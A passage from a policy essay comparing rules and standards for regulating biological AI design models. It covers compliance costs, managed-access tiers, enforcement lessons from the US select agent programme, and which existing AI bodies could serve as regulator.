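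In a Federal Register notice (2024), the CDC estimated that applying to register with the select agent programme would take five hours. Each registered organisation would then spend five and a half hours a year on the programme, with an hour each for its security plan, biosafety plan, incident response plan, self-inspection and training records, and half an hour for other records. Each amendment to the registration would take another hour. The CDC expected the whole programme to require about 3,500 hours a year.

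An hour seems very little for a security plan, even if the laboratory only updates an old one. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) reports that the CDC proposed a new estimate of 8,919 hours in September 2026. Part of the increase comes from a new form and a change in the number of respondents, and part corrects earlier underestimates. The select agent regulations had already been in force for two decades, so a first estimate for a new law on biological models could easily be less accurate. The CDC's hours also cover only paperwork. A laboratory must pay separately for locks and guards, as a developer would for servers and tests.

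Carter and Butchello asked organisations that had introduced or considered controls on biological tools and data what the work involved. The smaller ones mentioned cloud computing fees, legal fees for licences, and staff to check users. A small foundation spent significant time and money on lawyers because the scientists who supplied its datasets wanted different terms. Two US national laboratories reported no trouble with resources, and one of them already had the computers, the lawyers and the procedures for vetting people. None of these case studies gives a figure, and Carter and Butchello do not estimate the cost of evaluating a biological model. The kinds of expense the three invented developers would face are fairly clear, but the amounts are unknown.

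### Who pays when the model is harmless?

Anyone can apply a fixed rule's trigger without judging danger, so harmless models that cross the line cost their developers as much as dangerous ones do. The university group has to run tests designed for viruses on its crop model, and no evidence about crops can exempt it.

Training compute can be a poor measure of risk. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), lists the training compute of AlphaFold 3 as 1.38 × 10²³ operations and that of RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, as 2.14 × 10²⁰. The old US threshold would have covered AlphaFold 3 but not RFdiffusion, which fell below it by a factor of several hundred. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting the structures of existing ones. Small models can also perform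 well. A simple model called GEMME ranked tenth out of 72 on a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, ahead of some much larger models.

The think tank ITIF made the same objection to the Commerce Department's proposal for general AI models. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) adds that reporting duties could burden open-source projects more, because they often have no clear owner. If volunteers at several universities had built the small team's model together, it might be unclear who had to file the report.

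A standard avoids these mismatches, but a developer can't know that its model is low-risk until someone has assessed it, so nearly every model needs an assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 100 models a year and five are dangerous. A rule with a compute threshold covers 20 models, including two of the dangerous ones, and requires 150 hours of work on each. The developers of the 18 harmless models it covers spend 2,700 hours in total. Under a standard, if each assessment takes 30 hours, the developers of the 95 harmless models spend 2,850 hours.

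The total hours are similar, but the rule misses three dangerous models, and the standard takes up scarce experts' time. Better guidance could greatly reduce the hours required under the standard. If 80 of the 95 developers could rule out significant risk in two hours by reading official examples, the total would fall from 2,850 hours to 610.

### When only the developer knows its costs

A regulator may also have to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost without knowing what it costs each developer. Kaplow's model assumes this information is public. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption and find that a standard can reveal developers' costs but can also encourage them to hold back. Their main example is how much capital banks must hold, but the argument applies to any precaution that benefits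 other people.

Suppose a precaution brings the public a benefit B. It costs some developers c_L, which is less than B, and others c_H, which is more. Ideally only the low-cost developers would take it, but the regulator has to set the same requirement for everyone. If it writes a rule, it must decide in advance from its best guess at p, the share of developers with low costs. Requiring the precaution is worthwhile on average if

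pc_L + (1 − p)c_H < B

Suppose the precaution costs $50,000 for a low-cost developer (c_L) and $200,000 for a high-cost one (c_H), and its benefit is $100,000 per developer (B). The regulator should then require the precaution if it believes that more than two-thirds of developers have low costs.

Under a standard such as "take due care", developers act before they know exactly what the regulator will require. The regulator infers their costs from what they did and then sets the requirement. Developers who did too little have to add the precaution later, usually at a higher cost, and those who did too much have wasted money. Where there are many small developers, none can affect the requirement much, so the regulator can learn something about their costs from their behaviour.

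A single large developer may have a reason to delay a precaution. Suppose the precaution would bring the public a $100,000 benefit and would cost the developer $50,000 to include from the start, but $120,000 to add to a finished system. If the developer leaves it out until the regulator examines the system, a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not insist on it. The developer saves $50,000, and the public loses the $100,000 benefit. A rule announced beforehand would have prevented this. If adding the precaution later cost only $80,000, a regulator confident that the developer had low costs would insist on it, and the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

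Expensive corrections do not always make a standard less attractive. Kotowski and colleagues point out that the threat of a costly correction can make developers' early choices more informative to the regulator. They also find that standards become more attractive when the regulator is very unsure about costs, because it has more to learn. Their case for rules assumes that the regulator always enforces them, even against a developer whose costs turn out to be high. If the regulator tends to grant exemptions, a large company could plead high costs under a rule too.

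For biological models, the argument about strategic behaviour depends on which precaution the regulator wants. The invented company can add a filter to its hosted service fairly cheaply, so it gains little by leaving one out, and a standard could work. Training data is harder to correct. A large developer could include sensitive viral sequences, then tell the regulator that retraining would cost too much. And once somebody has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The threat of strategic behaviour is therefore a good reason for fixed rules about training data and publication, at least for large developers.

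University groups are too small to influence a standard in this way, but a regulator might still misread their choices. A group that took no precautions may not have thought about misuse, and an official who assumed it had weighed the costs would draw the wrong conclusion.

### What NTI's framework would add

Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI ties the checks on users to a tool's risk level and to the form of release.

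| Risk level | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to want the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to want the tool |

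The basic check covers contact details and an affiliation. If the user also needs a reason, the developer confirms the user's identity and looks for publications or other links to science. To check a specific project, it looks at grant documents, asks about the institution's oversight or contacts a colleague of the user who knows the plans. For risky orders, companies that sell synthetic DNA often also request signed approval from a biosafety officer.

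These checks are more definite than "reasonable precautions", and a regulator could accept them as a safe harbour. The developer would still have to use judgement to choose the level. To help with this, Carter and Butchello list possible misuses for eight types of tool, such as designing more harmful toxins with a protein-engineering tool. Such guidance could shorten the assessment of many harmless models.

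The university group's workload depends heavily on whether its model belongs at level 1 or level 2. The model resembles the broad, unvalidated foundation model that Carter and Butchello put at level 2, although it might seem to pose very little risk because it is restricted to plants and soil bacteria. At level 1, the group could publish the weights and have no further obligations. At level 2, it would need a registration process and a licence that let users share the model only with other legitimate users, and someone would have to answer requests after the grant ended. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought registration would not burden users much, but the group would do most of the work.

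The company that hosts its model would find the framework easier to follow, since it already has customer accounts. At level 3 it could check email addresses and affiliations, and at level 4 it would also have to confirm who its users were and why they wanted the tool. Carter and Butchello suggest watching for unusual numbers or patterns of requests and asking heavy users for more information. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that screening requests and outputs is poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose three tiers of "know your customer" checks, modelled on those banks use against money laundering. This would shift work from the company's programmers to the staff who deal with customers.

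Under the framework, the small team's obligations are fairly clear. The framework lists as a level 3 example a model that designs adeno-associated viruses able to evade existing immunity and is unlikely to work on other viruses. The team could not publish the model's weights openly. It would have to check each recipient's identity and reasons for wanting the model, and its licence would forbid recipients to pass the model on. If the team offered a hosted version instead, the checks would be simpler, but it would have to pay for servers.

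A shared platform could take over much of this work for small developers. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting and to pay for standard licences. Their interviewees warned that a platform would be expensive to run and that some foreign users might not trust one run by the US government. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

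A direct instruction can also save a developer a lot of work. In one of the case studies, a US national laboratory had built a detailed model of how epidemics spread through the American population. Its government sponsor told it plainly to restrict access, and the group thought deciding for itself would have been much harder. But the restriction made the group's results harder to publish, because few journals would accept work based on a model that other scientists couldn't use.

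### Would managed access burden useful research too much?

Rivera concludes that managed access is not the most appropriate control for current biological design tools. Most academic groups could not afford the servers for a hosted service or the people to maintain it, and would probably get no extra funding for either. Their scientists also have no special ability to tell which applicants are trustworthy. Rivera gives no figures, but the organisations in NTI's case studies described similar costs.

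*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. The university group could therefore spend more time on its release and get less credit for it.

Withholding a model's weights and code also limits its users. Scientists often train a model further to suit their own problem, which requires the weights, or connect it to other software, which requires the code. The small team's whole project depends on somebody else's weights. Carter and Butchello reply that some hosted services let users train a model on their own data without seeing the weights. They also argue that hosting can widen access, because many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run an open model.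 Both points are fair, but a hosted service is more useful to a biologist who wants an answer than to a programmer who wants to change how the model works.

Restrictions can also lead other scientists to repeat the developer's work. When AlphaFold 3 first appeared, researchers complained in an open letter that the journal's reviewers had not seen its code and that users could make only ten submissions a day. They warned that people would waste time recreating it, as others had already done with AlphaFold 2. If outsiders can build an equivalent model, restricting the original may only delay access, though a delay could still be useful.

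Rivera thinks that more capable tools may soon need oversight. The white paper recommends that federal agencies work with outside experts to define which capabilities are dangerous, develop tests for them and only then impose restrictions. Public laboratories would host high-risk models so that academics did not have to. Rivera thinks All of Us is a good template for user checks. This NIH programme gives researchers access to sensitive human health data after their institution signs an agreement and they take a course and pass an exam. One approval then covers all of a researcher's projects.

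Under that approach, the university group could publish its weights now, the company would not have to check its users, and the small team could keep using open models. They would have more to do once the agencies had set capability thresholds, but each would know which tests to run. In the meantime, anyone could download the small team's immune-escape model. Because an open release can't be undone, the case for waiting depends on current tools posing little danger. If even a few of them are dangerous, the savings in compliance costs could be small compared with the harm.

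## Which can be enforced, and what would the regulator need?

A rule is usually easier to enforce than a standard, because an official can often prove a breach from a few records. To prove that a developer fell below a standard, the regulator needs someone who understands both the model and the biology. Neither does much once a model's weights are public, so the timing of enforcement matters more than the choice between a rule and a standard.

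### Finding the developers

A regulator first has to find out which developers the law applies to. The US select agent programme can find the laboratories it covers more easily than a regulator of AI models could find developers, because pathogens need freezers and containment rooms, and a laboratory must get permission before it receives a listed agent from somebody else. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 records 231 approved transfers, 53 of them imports, and officials knew before each one who would receive which agent.

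Some holders still go undetected. Learn Laws cites a government notice of at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. In 2014, NIH found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the programme for Congress.

A biological AI model doesn't need laboratory storage, so its developers can rent computers in one country, work in another and upload the weights from a third. A research group with members in several countries can choose which of them publishes the model, whereas a laboratory can't move its containment suite abroad to avoid an inspection.

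Officials have at least some ways to check whether a model meets a compute trigger. Cloud companies know how much computing they sell to each customer, though usually not what the customer trains with it, and a law could require them to report large purchases. Officials could also estimate the compute used to train a published model from its size and training data. These methods fail for small training runs, such as the further training of Evo 2 on human viruses, which a cloud company would have had no reason to notice.

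If the trigger is "unreasonable risk", officials have no number to search for. A group that has never thought about misuse won't come forward, and nobody can tell from a model's name whether the group should have. Officials would have to assess the models on public repositories themselves, and by then other people could have downloaded them.

### Getting evidence

Select agent inspectors may enter any registered laboratory without warning. They read its plans and training records, inspect the rooms and interview staff. GAO reports that one or two inspectors need a day to inspect a simple laboratory, while a large one can take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

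An inspector enforcing a rule on AI models would need perhaps only the training log, the test results and the date the developer submitted them. She could also ask for the weights and rerun the test, which would be a better check than reading the developer's account of it. Under a standard, she would also have to find out what the developer knew about the risks and which precautions it considered and rejected. That would mean reading internal messages and interviewing people, some of whom may have left.

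Definite requirements can also lead inspectors to collect the wrong evidence. Many of the experts and laboratory staff whom GAO consulted complained about the time inspectors spent counting vials. The experts said this did little to prevent theft, because somebody could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Copying a model's weights is even easier to miss, because the original file doesn't change. To find out whether anyone has copied the weights, an inspector would do better to examine the log of who had access than to confirm that the file is still on the developer's server.

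Regulators also depend on what people choose to report. In an earlier review, the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, found that nearly 75% of registered organisations had reported no theft, loss or release of an agent from 2013 to 2015, and officials worried that some were not reporting everything. A deadline for reporting incidents is a clear rule, but an authority can enforce it only if it learns of the incident another way.

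### Proving a breach

Officials at the US Department of Agriculture, which helps run the select agent programme, told GAO that security was much easier to inspect than safety. An inspector can see whether a door has a lock, but has more difficulty establishing whether staff carry out their procedures safely. Some requirements in a law on AI models would likewise be easier to check than others. A regulator could compare dates to see whether a developer submitted its test results before uploading the weights. It may need several experts to decide whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, and the developer can hire experts of its own.

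A duty that looks like a rule can still be hard to enforce if the law leaves out a detail. Each organisation registered with the Federal Select Agent Program must inspect itself at least once a year. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) found that 18 of 21 organisations reported inspecting everywhere they should have. But 15 of the 24 government inspectors surveyed said these internal inspections were not always thorough enough. Officials thought an internal inspection should cover ten of the regulations' 22 sections, but the published guidance did not clearly say so. The samples were small and hand-picked, so the proportions may not hold for the whole programme. Still, a law that told developers to "evaluate" a model without naming the tests would probably cause inspectors the same trouble.

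Inspectors can also demand more than the regulations require. Several laboratories told GAO that some inspectors had treated their own views of best practice as regulatory requirements. GAO also found that the programme had been inconsistent about which violations it referred for investigation. In 2017 the programme adopted guidance that sorts violations by severity and gives the enforcement options for each level. This made officials' discretion more like a set of rules and let laboratories know what to expect.

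### Remedies after publication

The select agent programme can stop work at a dangerous laboratory. Under its guidance, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a suspended organisation must end all work with its select agents but may keep them in secure storage. Officials can revoke the registration if even storage isn't secure. Other authorities can fine an organisation up to $500,000 and an individual up to $250,000 for each violation. Criminal penalties include up to five years in prison.

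Suspension works for biological agents because officials know which freezer holds them. It would work in much the same way for a model on a hosted service, but not for published weights. A fine may discourage the next developer, but everyone who downloaded the model still has it, including people no court can identify.

A court could still order the developer to delete its own copy and ask the hosting site to do the same. Anyone who hadn't yet downloaded the model would then have to find it elsewhere, which may put off casual users. Officials could also ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to watch for the kinds of sequence the model produces. These steps might reduce the harm, but neither they nor a larger fine would restore the developer's control over the model.

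Review before release lets a regulator refuse while a refusal still has some effect. It also makes a breach much easier to prove. If the law forbids publication without approval, a clerk can confirm a breach by checking that the model is public and has no approval on file. The official who decides whether to approve the model may have to apply a standard such as "unreasonable risk", but a court that punishes unauthorised publication doesn't have to. Lawmakers can therefore use a standard for the decision and a rule for the offence.

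The regulator would have to decide quickly, however. Laboratories told GAO that the select agent programme took from a couple of weeks to more than a year to approve changes to a registration, and one lost its grant while it waited. A statute could set a deadline, but it would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, an overworked office will let through models that nobody has examined. Automatic refusal would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones and give researchers a good reason to publish from another country.

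A developer could also ignore the requirement and upload the model. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring the main hosting sites to ask for proof of approval before accepting a model the law covers. That would stop most honest mistakes, but probably not a determined person, who could use a file-sharing site instead.

### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

A developer can stop just short of a compute threshold, as Kennedy's argument about rules would predict, and can also prepare for a known test. A model may pass because the developer left out a dangerous ability, which later training may restore. Some developers leave abilities out in good faith, but others might do so to pass the test, knowing that somebody else will complete the model. A rule based only on the test score treats both groups the same.

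US banking law has dealt with a similar problem. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers made several smaller deposits instead. Congress then made it a crime to split up deposits to avoid the report. A law on AI models could likewise forbid developers to arrange their training to avoid review. A prosecutor would have to prove why a developer stopped training when it did, and the developer can nearly always say that it ran out of money. The threshold would remain a rule, but prosecuting evasion would require the kind of evidence about motives that makes standards expensive to enforce.

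IAPS finds the evidence ambiguous on whether checklists are easier to game. A clear list leaves fewer ambiguities to exploit, but people who know what an inspector will check can fix those things and neglect the rest. IAPS suggests keeping the list secret, changing it often and inspecting without notice. These measures make cheating harder, but they also reduce the certainty that makes a rule attractive.

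Under a standard, a developer can instead write a risk assessment that reaches the answer it wants. The select agent programme, which has experience of this, commissioned a review of how registered laboratories assess risk. For that review, Sandia National Laboratories' *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2016) drew on published research, interviews and an expert panel. Sandia's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2016), a presentation of the preliminary findings, reports the regulators' view that laboratories' assessments "support what the entity wants to do".

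A risk assessment that supports what a laboratory wants to do isn't always a bad sign, since a laboratory that examines its plans carefully and concludes that it can go ahead will also produce one. The problem is when the laboratory decides first and writes the assessment afterwards. *What IS risk assessment?* (Burnett, 2019), a talk by the lead author of the Sandia report, reports that assessments were often "back-filled" to justify decisions about precautions, and that different people used different data and assumptions. Of 44 responses about how laboratories assessed risk, half described a site-specific template, and only one involved comparing the work with scenarios of what might go wrong.

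A developer that wants to publish could test its model only on viruses the model handles badly, or assume that any attacker would be unskilled, and it might have a respectable reason for either choice. The regulator could limit this with rules about how to apply the standard. It could specify which tests to run and which kinds of attacker to consider, and require a first assessment before training begins, when the developer has less to lose from a bad result.

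A regulator can reject an assessment she recognizes as self-serving, but she may have no power to act on a dangerous model that falls just below a threshold. If she isn't skilled enough to recognize a self-serving assessment, however, the standard will protect the public less than a crude test would.

### How much capacity does the select agent programme need?

The select agent programme is a useful guide to the staff a regulator might need, since it oversees a few hundred organisations doing technical work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. IAPS reports about 300 registered organisations in 2016 and roughly ten suspensions or revocations by then. GAO has slightly more exact figures, and the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 and summary of inspection reports for 2025 have more recent ones.

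| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 276 in December 2016 | 230 in December 2024 |
| Suspensions or revocations | 10 from 2003 to 2016 | None in 2024 |
| Inspection reports finished within the target time | About 73% of CDC's in 2016 | 88% of the whole programme's in 2025 |

Officials act more often than the number of suspensions suggests. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that CDC took compliance action against 14% of organisations from 2013 to 2015, mostly by referring them to other authorities. In 2024, one organisation entered a voluntary plan to correct serious problems. Officials also referred one organisation for possible penalties, notified the FBI of 14 matters, and barred 18 people from access after background checks.

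IAPS takes the ten suspensions and revocations as a sign that the programme has prevented risky behaviour. That seems plausible, but a low number could mean either that laboratories comply or that inspectors miss violations. The programme reports that since 2003, work with select agents in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public. This is a good record, but nobody knows what would have happened without the inspections. The programme failed to prevent one military laboratory from sending live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

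The programme takes a lot of people to run. In August 2017 it had 62 posts for inspectors, about one for every four or five registered organisations. Seven of the 51 posts at CDC were vacant. The inspectors were federal employees, most with advanced degrees and many with doctorates, and they often spent a third to half of their time travelling. The programme made 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for each organisation.

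A regulator of AI models could avoid the travel, but its staff would need rarer skills. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office receives 100 models a year. Checking that the forms and test results are complete takes two hours per model, or 200 hours a year, which one person could do part-time. Judging whether each release poses an unreasonable risk takes 60 hours per model, or 6,000 hours a year, which is enough work for about four full-time specialists. Each would need to understand both virology and machine learning. If 20 models arrived before the same conference deadline, reviewing them would occupy all four specialists for seven and a half weeks.

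### Why a checklist asks less of an inspector

The writer of a checklist decides in advance which precautions are good enough, so the inspector only has to check that they are in place. In a risk-based inspection, the inspector has to judge whether the laboratory has identified the right dangers and whether its precautions match them. IAPS, citing the full Sandia report, says that checklists require less technical expertise from government auditors.

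The Sandia review found that inspectors and laboratories tended to follow checklists, even though the regulations call for plans based on a risk assessment. According to the preliminary findings, inspectors looked at a laboratory's own assessment only when compliance was "grey". The reviewers also questioned what a local assessment added, since the government had already chosen the agents, the containment levels and most of the precautions. Laboratories mostly saw no need to change their procedures. Some programme staff wanted a tool that would combine the agents, the animals and the existing safeguards into a single risk score, so they would know where to concentrate before a visit. Experts would then use their judgment to design the score, and inspectors would apply something closer to a rule.

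GAO wanted the programme to focus its inspections on the riskiest work. The programme already scored laboratories on factors such as past findings, but it had never formally assessed which activities were most dangerous. Some of GAO's experts thought inspectors had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures were safe and effective, and that this might have contributed to accidental releases in 2014 and 2015. The programme replied that laboratories were responsible for checking their own procedures. GAO made 11 recommendations, including an assessment of risky activities and a joint plan for staffing and training, and both departments agreed.

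Lack of expertise was part of the difficulty. CDC's inspectors told GAO that they needed more training to keep up with new laboratory techniques, but they seldom had the time or money for it. At the Department of Agriculture, a security specialist had to inspect ventilation systems, which were outside his field. IAPS notes that earlier proposals to make the programme more risk-based failed, and suggests that inspectors may have lacked the expertise or officials may have feared being blamed for a wrong assessment.

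Great Britain and Canada already inspected laboratories according to risk. British inspectors considered which pathogens a laboratory held, how it used them and what an accident could do, and they could take scientific questions to outside committees. That arrangement would suit a small AI regulator, which could keep a few permanent staff and call on a virologist when needed. Canada relied more on the scientists in each laboratory to manage their own risks, and Canadian officials pointed out that these scientists are in the most danger if something goes wrong. Developers of AI models don't have that incentive, because publishing a dangerous model puts them at no more risk than anybody else.

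### Who could do the job now?

Of the three best-known public bodies that examine advanced AI, only the EU AI Office can compel developers to act, and only for general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce developers' duties for these models under the AI Act since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights have been published, however, a recall can reach only the copies that the developer or a cooperative website controls.

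The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A €15 million fine would ruin a university laboratory. But the Act does not require official approval before release, and an academic model may fall outside it. A group with no property in Europe might also not pay. The Act generally requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but it exempts open-source models that don't pose a systemic risk.

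In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. They include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so only some work on safety. That year the Commission also invited outside bids for technical assistance that included assessing chemical and biological risks. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can warn the office about a dangerous model.

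The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. It cannot demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. Its remit includes biosecurity, and it can draw on expertise from other government agencies. In 2024, under its former name, it set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks, with members from NIH and the Departments of Defense and Energy. The centre is small, and a law requiring it to review every biological model would have to give it new powers and many more staff.

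The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has more than 100 technical staff, including a team that studies chemical and biological misuse. Companies have voluntarily let it test models before release, but it has no legal power to require this. Most of its work concerns general-purpose systems. Like anyone else, it can download and examine an open biological model without permission, but only after the developer has published it.

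The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, has no regulatory role, so it does not fill the gap. The announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, largely in computing and access to their models. The lab will work with the UK's medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, but the announcement mentions no power to inspect developers or approve model releases.

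The lab could train the people a regulator of biological models would need, or it could hire them before the regulator can. The lab would be an awkward choice to serve as that regulator, because GAO's first test of effective oversight is that the overseer should be separate from those it oversees. The lab's partners include Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models.
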